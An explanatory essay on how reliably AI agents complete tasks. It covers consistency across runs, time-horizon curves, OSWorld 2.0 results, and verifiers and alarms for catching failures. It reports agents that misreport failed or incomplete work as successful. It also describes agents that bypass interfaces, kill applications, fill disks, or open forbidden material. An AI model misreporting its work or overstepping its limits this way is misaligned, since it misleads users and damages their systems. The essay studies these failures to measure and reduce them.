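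Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, and calibration scores on the dashboard range from 0.36 to 0.93. Discrimination scores range only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate of the 15 agents succeeds 80.0% of the time but has the lowest discrimination score, so its confidence is barely better than chance at picking out its failures. On GAIA, discrimination has not improved and has worsened in some of the newest models. On tau-bench it has generally improved, but most models' confidence ratings were still so uninformative that setting aside low-confidence tasks worked about as well as setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

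For unsupervised use, discrimination matters more than calibration. A user could let an agent with good discrimination finish the tasks it rates highest and check only the rest, even if every confidence rating were 20 points too high. Timing also matters, because ratings given after a task ends can help a user decide whether to check a spreadsheet, but they come too late to stop the agent from sending an email.

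### Objections to the index

The most obvious objection is that the index depends on how its designers chose and weighted the measures. An agent loses points for solving the same task by a different route, which matters to an auditor but hardly at all to someone who wants a dentist's appointment moved. Two agents on the dashboard have the same overall score, 0.76, although one succeeds 27.6% of the time and the other 46.7%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the choices are subjective. They reply that users can reweight or drop measures to suit their purpose, and that they settled on the list before running the experiments, so the results couldn't influence it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts similar measures and avoids the problem by not combining them into one score.

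The comparison between accuracy and reliability also depends on the scale. The reliability index rises by only 0.18 from the lowest score on the dashboard to the highest, but its distance from a perfect score shrinks by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. Accuracy's distance from a perfect score shrinks by about three quarters. By this measure, reliability is improving, though less than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues concede in their post that slower progress than accuracy isn't necessarily slow, and that agents would be perfectly reliable within three years if progress continued in a straight line. They don't believe it will, because they expect each further cut in failures to be hard.

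The tau-bench results rest on very few tasks. The original airline set had 50, but Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them in 2025. That left 26 clean tasks, each worth almost four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They found that accuracy and predictability were better on the clean tasks than on the full set, because a faulty answer key makes a correct, confident agent seem overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Bad grading therefore explains some of the apparent unreliability, but probably not the variation from run to run.

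Rabanser and colleagues answer a deeper objection, that reliability will come with capability and so needs no separate measurement. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but say that agents are still far from that point. Until agents reach it, two with equal accuracy can differ in whether their failures are confined to a known group of tasks.

Still, simple arithmetic partly supports the objection. If an agent's chance of success on a task rises from 80% to 85%, its chance of five successes in a row rises from 33% to 44%. Someone who needs a task done correctly every week benefits from that improvement even if the agent hasn't become more consistent in Princeton's sense. But they can't use this arithmetic to decide which of two equally accurate agents to trust.

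### Repeated runs of newer models

Newer models still succeed at least once on far more tasks than they complete every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. The agents used software tools rather than the screen. An attempt counted as a success only if the records ended up exactly right, with nothing else changed.

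| Model | Average success rate | pass^20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5's average success rate is only nine points higher than Kimi-K3's, but it solved nearly three times as many tasks on all 20 attempts (pass^20). If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%. Instead, about 71% of its successes came from tasks it never failed, compared with about 31% for Kimi-K3. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but reliably solved only about one in nine.

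Agents rarely succeed every time on hard programming tasks either. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran each of seven models five times on 100 programming tasks, chosen because current models find them hard. The two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 67.3% and 63.7% of the available marks on average, yet on 80 of the tasks no model earned full marks on all five runs. Inconsistency may not be the only reason for this gap. The averages include partial marks, so an agent that leaves out the same requirement every time can score well without ever earning full marks.

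Consistency can also vary with the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis with three attempts per task, found that GPT-6 Astra either passed all three attempts or failed all three on every task in one group. On another group, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54.2% of the tasks and every time on 31.2%.

Results like these are still hard to find for the latest models, sometimes because testers repeat the runs but publish only the average. In *sudo L7* (2026), which tests coding agents on the work of senior engineers, Claude Fable 5.2 tried each task three times and passed 52.2% of its attempts. The benchmark's leaderboard gives no results for individual tasks, so a reader can't tell whether Fable 5.2 solves about half the tasks every time or all of them about half the time. In March 2026 the Princeton researchers asked NIST, the US standards agency, to recommend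 that testers publish how much each task's result varies between runs (*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026).

Even 20 runs are too few to show that an agent can safely work alone on something important. An agent that fails 14% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of completing 20 runs without a mistake. To rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row. Ruling out a 0.1% failure rate would take about 3,000.

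## Why success falls as tasks get longer

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the task. If every action has the same chance of going wrong and the agent can never repair an error, its chance of finishing is its success rate per action raised to the power of the number of actions. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks. Under these assumptions, an agent that got 99% of its actions right would finish a task of that length 4% of the time. It would need to get 99.78% right to finish half the time, and 99.997% right, or about one error in 32,000 actions, to finish 99% of the time.

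Real agents do far better than this because they notice and undo some of their errors. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 made progress with 92.5% of its clicks. If any click that made no progress had ruined the task, the model would complete a 190-action task about once in three million attempts. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 190 actions per task and completed 18.5% of the tasks. The two tests differ, and some tasks are much shorter than the average, but these facts explain little of the gap, so most of the wasted clicks must have done no lasting harm.

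Success on a long task depends on how often the agent makes an error that it doesn't repair. An agent that errs on 1% of its actions but fixes nine errors in ten would finish a 318-action task 73% of the time, as would an agent that errs on 0.1% of its actions and fixes none. But some errors are much harder to spot than a missed click. If the agent misreads a hotel bill at step 20 and types the wrong amount into a form at step 250, nothing on the screen looks wrong.

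### Time horizons

The number of steps is a poor measure of a task's length, because one agent may need 95 steps for a task that takes another agent 300. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR times paid professionals on the tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on this curve is 50%.

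*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that METR's 50% horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best model in METR's first results, from March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. By the same rule, paying a bill every month is a short task done many times. For errands like that, the 50% horizon is less useful than the length of task an agent can complete nearly every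 time.

### From 50% to 99%

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises, to about a third of T50 at 80% and a seventieth at 99%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with the 59-minute horizon, the formula gives 19 minutes at 80% success. METR's own estimate was 15.

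Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the two formulas give these results:

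| Success rate required | Longest task, constant risk | Longest task, falling risk (k = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |

An agent whose risk of failure falls during a task does better on very long tasks than one whose risk stays constant. At ten times the horizon, it succeeds about 6% of the time instead of 0.1%. It does worse on short tasks, because more of its failures come early.

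One possible reason for the falling risk is that some tasks are harder per minute than others. Ord pointed out in 2025 that, if so, an agent that gets through the first part of a task is probably doing one of the easier ones. The risk would then seem to fall even if it stayed constant within each task. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An 84-second horizon would therefore apply to a task drawn at random from METR's collection, and the same agent might still get some much longer tasks right every time.

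For people, Hamilton estimated k at about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord had earlier suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also noted that pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern, so the pattern isn't firm evidence that agents are worse at recovering from mistakes.

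METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls with task length. Hamilton found that this curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. For the 27-hour agent, that would be about 28 minutes instead of 84 seconds. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

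Even with a single type of curve, the estimated horizon can depend heavily on how failures on easy tasks are treated. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. A log-logistic curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of less than half a minute. This is partly because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the agent's record had only improved. A curve through the new points would give a 99% horizon of roughly four minutes.

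METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because of this sensitivity. A reliable figure would also need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are hard to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could distort the result. METR does expect the 99% horizon to grow at about the same pace as the others, but nobody knows whether it is currently seconds or half an hour.

### How far the 27 hours applies

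The pace of improvement is much better established than the length of the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the times people take to complete the tasks. The horizon's doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

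METR had little data on long tasks until recently. In January 2026, it more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, but only to 31 (METR, 2026). It later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The November update added longer tasks.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are largely programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with complete instructions and a clear test of success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

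Records from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their research tasks. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. By his numbers, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes. However, Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from an index of other test scores, not from METR's own measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, which would make the internal horizons look too short, though Naam responds to this objection.

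Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but in its 2025 comparison horizons were much shorter for screen use than for software. An agent that can do a day's programming may therefore still fail at an hour of forms and email.

### OSWorld 2.0

The most direct evidence on long screen tasks comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026. It contains 108 workflows. The median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times the median for the original OSWorld, and around 70% take a skilled person more than an hour.

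In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's guidelines, find receipts in an email inbox, match them to charges on a bank website and get the employee's details from an old report. Meanwhile, a new email may arrive that changes what belongs in the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user before submitting.

XLANG Lab built 31 imitation websites for such tasks, including a bank, an email service and a team chat, because live pages had changed or blocked the agent in the original test. Another AI model plays the user and answers the agent's questions from a fixed set of facts. Two people worked through every task to check that it was possible and that the scoring matched the instructions.

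When the agent stops, scripts check an average of about 27 requirements per task, such as whether the claim has the right account code. An AI judge checks the requirements that a script can't easily test, which make up about 12% of the total score. The benchmark reports a partial score, which is the average share of checked requirements that the agent met per task, and binary completion, which is the share of tasks in which it met all of them.

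The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and scored 49.5% with partial credit. On the original OSWorld, leading agents were completing about 80% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt, or just under $200 per completed task.

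Agents completed a smaller share of tasks as the tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model tested completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. Since both agents succeeded far less than half the time even on the shortest tasks, their 50% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time) must be well under 45 minutes on this test. METR had estimated that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. The two tests are graded differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

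Short tasks can also be hard for agents. Judged by agents' average partial scores, only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were easy, and 44% were hard. Some required quick reactions. One travel site had a pop-up that kept moving. A person could close it with little trouble, but the agent clicked where the close button had been in its last screenshot, and the button had already moved. Yuan and colleagues conclude that trends in METR's software horizons apply only partly to computer use.

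### What went wrong on the long tasks

Yuan and colleagues examined the runs and found that agents could usually click and write code well enough. They failed more often because they lost track of the task:

- They forgot constraints. An agent might read a naming rule or a required file format at the start and ignore it later. In the expense task, exact amounts and details of attachments drifted before the agent submitted the claim, because it had kept them only in a compressed record of its own reasoning.
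- They missed updates. In a purchasing task, chat messages replaced an earlier rule and then changed the budget while the agent was already working. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but overlooked a colleague's approval of one purchase.
- They guessed instead of asking. In a student visa task, the weaker agents submitted an application without the required financial evidence, although they could have asked the simulated user for it.
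- They skipped checks. Agents treated submitting the expense claim as the end of the job, even when fields were wrong or documents were missing.

Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark, adds on its *Computer Use* page that agents repeated work or kept following outdated plans.

These failures help explain why errors compound. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them, although the agents left most tasks incomplete and so clearly had mistakes to fix. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

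GPT-5.5 fully completed about 13% of tasks whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps. MiniMax M3 switched between code and the screen the most, and it scored zero on 45% of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues caution that it was also a weaker model, so the switching may not have caused the failures.

When agents got stuck, they sometimes took risky shortcuts. In about a third of 216 runs, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface a user would see. One agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio onto a machine with about 398 MB free and filled the disk. Such shortcuts can raise an agent's score even if they damage the user's computer.

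### Scores since June

Scores have risen a good deal since the launch. Steel.dev collects these results, all for agents with a limit of 500 steps:

| Agent | Who ran the test | Partial score | Binary completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Sai | Simular, its developer | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
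| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, its developer | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests differed. XLANG Lab changed tasks and grading between the June and August releases, and Anthropic made further changes for its run of Claude Fable 5.1. Some testers also leave tasks out. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests a method for learning unfamiliar software, uses the 82 tasks that work offline and counts one as zero because its setup failed. OpenAI also used the offline tasks for GPT-6 Astra, and Steel.dev lists only a partial score for that model.

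The tools and the grader vary too. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on all 108 tasks from the June release, but its agent could type commands, while the main official runs typically relied on the screen alone. The same Qwen model served as the agent, the simulated user and the AI judge, so it partly graded its own work.

Repeated tests of the same model give some idea of how much these differences matter. Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 70.6% from Anthropic, 70.2% in OpenAI's table and 68.3% from Snorkel AI. These scores are close, so the rise of nearly eleven points in binary completion from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 probably reflects real progress. Claude Fable 5.1's 41.7% has no similar check, and it is unclear how much of its lead comes from the changed tasks and grading.

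### Half-finished work

An agent has to be very accurate on each requirement to complete a whole task. If a task had 27 requirements and the agent's chance of meeting each were independent of the others, it would need to meet each one 97.5% of the time to complete the task half the time. With a 54.8% chance for each, it would complete about one task in 11 million. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but completed about one task in five, because it got some tasks entirely right and others mostly wrong.

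We can also work out from the two scores how much each agent did on the tasks it didn't complete. Completed tasks count as 100%, so Claude Opus 4.8 must have met an average of about 43% of the requirements on the rest, and Claude Fable 5.1 about 62%. Agents are therefore completing more tasks and also getting further through the ones they fail.

The value of partly finished work depends on the task. If an agent builds 62% of a presentation, someone can finish it and still save time. But if an agent submits an expense claim with the wrong account code, the finance office may return it, and the user then has to find the error among everything the agent got right. Doing the whole job by hand might have been quicker.

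Sai completed 28% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, so a person would have had to finish or correct the other 72%. Its partial score was 73%. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, misreads that score as meaning that the agent could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human intervention.

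## Noticing and reporting mistakes

Suppose two agents each fail at one task in ten. The first reports that it couldn't move a dentist's appointment, so its user phones the clinic. The second fails silently by reporting that it has moved the appointment when it hasn't, and its user finds out from a bill for the missed visit. The first agent is much safer to leave unsupervised because its user knows which tasks still need doing.

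Most agents report some of their failures and miss others. How far a user can trust the results depends on the success rate p, the share of failures that the agent or a checker flags, s, and the share of successes it flags by mistake, f. If the user accepts everything without a flag, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

(1 − p)(1 − s) / [(1 − p)(1 − s) + p(1 − f)]

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks, flags 80% of its failures (s = 0.8) and wrongly flags 10% of its successes (f = 0.1). Out of 100 tasks, it flags eight of the ten failures and nine of the 90 successes. The user accepts the other 83 results, of which two, or 2.4%, are wrong. If the agent instead flags 13% of its failures and none of its successes (s = 0.13, f = 0), the user accepts about 99 results, of which nearly nine, or 8.8%, are wrong. With no flags at all, 10% of accepted results would be wrong.

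### A test of office work

The 0.13 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026), which describes a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and acted only through clicks and keystrokes. A script checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%.

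Doing this work in the browser cost more than editing the files with code. An attempt by Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code. For Opus 5.5, the figures were $2.90 and $0.94. The top models also scored two to three points higher with code.

Five models, including Terra and Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen was the main remaining problem, causing between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models Artificial Analysis audited. Two tasks that involved following a drawn line accounted for most of the leading models' losses, and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50 tasks.

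A misread value is hard for an agent to notice, because if it reads 1,386 as 1,336 and types that into a report, everything it does afterwards is consistent with the wrong number. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. The other 51 are the 13% used above for s. That value is rough, because an attempt with one wrong cell may still be useful, and because weaker models probably produced most of the 400, since the best ones lost few points. Setting f to zero assumes that agents never cast doubt on correct work.

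The title is fair if "solved" means operating these three programs with a short brief and the files provided. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, and none produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. But the 98% is an average score that includes partial credit, not the share of files that were entirely correct. It also doesn't carry over to long jobs that span several programs, since completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 are much lower.

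### Failures reported as successes

Agents report failures as successes in other kinds of work too. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus on the 361 OSWorld tasks. It failed 71 of them and claimed success on 64 of those. In about 9,100 calls to the model, the agent never used the action for declaring a failure. It succeeded on 80.3% of all the tasks, and its claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, so a user would learn almost nothing from a claim of success.

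The agent's reasoning during a run was more revealing than its final report. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles," and later called the task done. It wrote about being stuck or changing approach in 83% of the failed runs and 45% of the successful ones. Part of this difference arose because failed runs were longer.

An agent can also leave out part of the work without saying so. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents files to review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

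Some of the newest models report more honestly. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, with another AI model playing users who phrased the same request in different ways. In runs where a rephrased request lowered the agent's score, MiniMax M3's final message misstated the outcome 58% of the time when the task was to find information and 38% when it was to take an action. The figures were 12% and 14% for GPT-6 Astra, and 24% and 6% for Claude Opus 5.5.

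Asking agents how confident they are doesn't solve the problem, because, as the Princeton researchers found, their ratings barely separate successes from failures.

### Checking the result

The simplest remedy is for the agent to check the final state before it reports. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an Amazon purchase. The researchers arranged for it to receive a false success message, and it declared the task finished at step five without checking the order's status.

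Rereading its own work helps an agent catch actions that never took effect, but it helps much less with misread numbers. If the agent misread a figure as 1,336 and put that in its report, it will find 1,336 there when it checks. To catch the mistake, it has to go back to the source, preferably by a different method, such as reading the file with code. Agents also often skip checks entirely, as they did on OSWorld 2.0.

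An agent can detect some failures before it changes anything. The agent in Kumar and colleagues' experiment began each task by inspecting files and windows without altering them. Based on this inspection, it refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones.

Their main proposal is an alarm that monitors the agent for signs of trouble as it works, such as remarks about trying a different approach, unusually long outputs and returns to the same screen. It adds up these signs step by step and goes off when the total passes a threshold. It caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and gave false alarms on 6.6% of the successes. Handing the flagged tasks to a stronger planning model raised the number fully solved from 290 to 305. But the alarm often misses quick failures in which the agent shows no apparent signs of trouble.

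A second model can also judge the finished run, though early checkers were too lenient. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers with human judgments on two sets of web tasks. An older one, from the WebVoyager benchmark, passed 45% of the failed runs in one set and 60% in the other. The researchers' own Universal Verifier passed 1% and 8%. It writes a list of requirements before it sees the run, then finds the screenshots most relevant to each one and gives them more weight than the agent's account. It also checks for side effects, such as an unwanted item in a shopping cart.

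This strictness has a price, because the Universal Verifier also rejected about 31% of the good runs. The table shows what each kind of check would do for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, if the measured rates carried over:

| Check | s | f | Accepted results that are wrong | Tasks flagged for the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Agents' own reports in the office test | 0.13 | 0 (assumed) | 8.8% | 1.3% |
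| Kumar and colleagues' alarm | 0.42 | 0.07 | 6.4% | 10% |
| Universal Verifier, second set | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.3% | 37% |

With the Universal Verifier, someone who delegates ten tasks a day would have to check nearly four instead of all ten, and about three of those would be fine. The runs in both sets came from Fara-7B, a small model, so these rates may not hold for a stronger agent, whose mistakes may be subtler.

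People miss failures as well. When Rosset and colleagues showed outside reviewers the verifier's reasoning, the reviewers changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure.

Stricter checking doesn't always reject so much good work. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), human reviewers checked 480 runs that a model had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. They judged 475 of the accepted runs fully successful, and only 25 of the rejected ones. But model judges can do very badly when they have to rely on a misleading record. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, reported 75.8% of their failures as successes. The best model judge had a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than chance. The judges tended to treat longer, more complex series of actions as evidence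 of success.

### Several attempts

Another remedy is to run the agent several times and keep the best result. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues did this with Agent S3 in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025). For each action, a model compares the screen before and after and writes down what changed. A judge then compares these accounts across all the runs and picks one run.

With GPT-5, Agent S3 solved 62.6% of OSWorld tasks in a single run and 69.9% when the judge picked from ten runs. Using five runs from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5 raised this to 72.6%. Comparing the runs directly worked better than rating each one separately. With the smaller GPT-5 mini, single runs averaged 49.8%, while picking from ten runs gave 50.4% with separate ratings and 60.2% with direct comparison.

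The judge can pick a successful run only if there is one. With two runs from each of the two larger models, at least one run succeeded on 79.1% of the tasks, and the judge picked a successful run on 71.6%. In one case, the model describing the runs missed a minus sign. If every run fails, the judge still picks one, so this method raises the success rate but doesn't show the user which results are wrong.

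Repeated runs also cost more and need a safe environment. One run cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost over $7, not including the cost of judging them. Each run has to start from the same state, which is easy with copies of a virtual machine but not with a real email account or shopping cart, where one attempt can interfere with the next.

An agent can also keep trying until a checker accepts a result. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this approach can raise accuracy only up to a limit if the checker ever accepts wrong results. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, and the checker rejects right results with probability f and wrong results with probability s, then an attempt has a chance of p(1 − f) of being right and accepted, and a chance of (1 − p)(1 − s) of being wrong and accepted. More attempts make it likelier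 that the checker will accept something, but they don't change the ratio between those two chances, so the share of accepted results that are wrong is the same for unlimited attempts as for one.

Consider­ing a checker that catches 80% of an agent's mistakes and wrongly rejects 10% of its correct results, 2.4% of accepted results are wrong on a task the agent gets right 90% of the time. On a task it gets right 10% of the time, two thirds of accepted results are wrong. Easy tasks usually pass on the first try, so most retries go to hard ones, where an accepted result is more likely to be wrong.

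Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming problems. They used ordinary tests as the checker, then much more thorough tests to find out which accepted programs worked. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. If mistakes were harmful enough, it was best not to try at all. The numbers apply only to those programming problems, but there is a limit to what repeated attempts can achieve with any checker that sometimes passes bad work.

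Retries also do little if the agent makes the same mistake each time. For four of the models in Artificial Analysis' office test, 29% to 54% of the lost points came from items the model got wrong on every attempt.

### Stopping to ask

If the request is unclear, checking the result may not help, because the checker may not know what the user wanted either. The agent can prevent the failure by asking the user a question, but a needless question, like any false alarm, wastes the user's time.

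Agents often guess what an ambiguous request means. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that combine a browser with first-person images. On 28 tasks with ambiguous requests, agents using Terra, Gemini and Doubao models reached the correct result a total of 64 times. In 55 of those, the agent made its choice without first establishing what the user meant.

Models differ greatly in how often they ask for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions with incomplete instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, when an agent may already have acted on a wrong guess.

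Among newer models, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 53.5% of the tasks that required an action and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%. They asked much less often when the task was to find information, and the other seven models hardly ever did. Many of the questions were also poor. Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

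Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its average task completion, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be chance. The simulated users may partly explain this, since 78% of their answers in the main experiment added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted it. Clearer instructions did raise success in the OSWorld experiments, but the model that wrote them could see the scoring code.

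Even if the agent had asked the user perfect questions, that would have prevented only some of the failures in Li and colleagues' test. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent had worked on a requirement the user had stated and still got it wrong. Of those runs that lost points, 17.1% did so solely because of things the user hadn't mentioned.

Developers can train agents to judge better when to ask questions. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. The test measured only how the agent responded to written instructions, so it doesn't show whether the agent would judge as well in the middle of a long task on a screen.

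Unstated rules are harder for agents to deal with. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 tasks and tested five models in four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the rules were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that followed the rules fell by 73.0 points.

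Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents asked would have helped them finish some of the incomplete work but prevented few of the rule violations. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but nothing in the request prompts it to ask about a prohibition that has been left out. In one scheduling task, the researchers deleted the instruction not to open certain secret material. An agent could then open it, finish the schedule and report success.

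## Permissions, confirmations and undo

How much supervision an agent needs depends on what its mistakes cost as well as how often it makes them. A simple rule combines the two. Let the agent act without a check when

p × L < C

where p is the chance of an error, L is the loss an error would cause and C is the cost of checking.

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, and a check takes one minute, which the user values at 50 cents. The losses here are rough guesses:

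| Action | Loss from an error | Expected loss at 2% | Agent can act alone if it errs less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar entry | $10 | $0.20 | 1 time in 20 |
| $50 order, returns accepted | $15 | $0.30 | 1 time in 30 |
| $50 order, no returns | $50 | $1.00 | 1 time in 100 |
| $2,000 bank transfer, no recall | $2,000 | $40.00 | 1 time in 4,000 |

This agent can fill in the calendar by itself, and it can place an order if the shop accepts returns. Someone should review the other two actions before the agent takes them.

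The rule assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only a share s of errors, checking saves s × p × L on average, so spending a minute to check the no-returns order isn't worth it if s is below a half.

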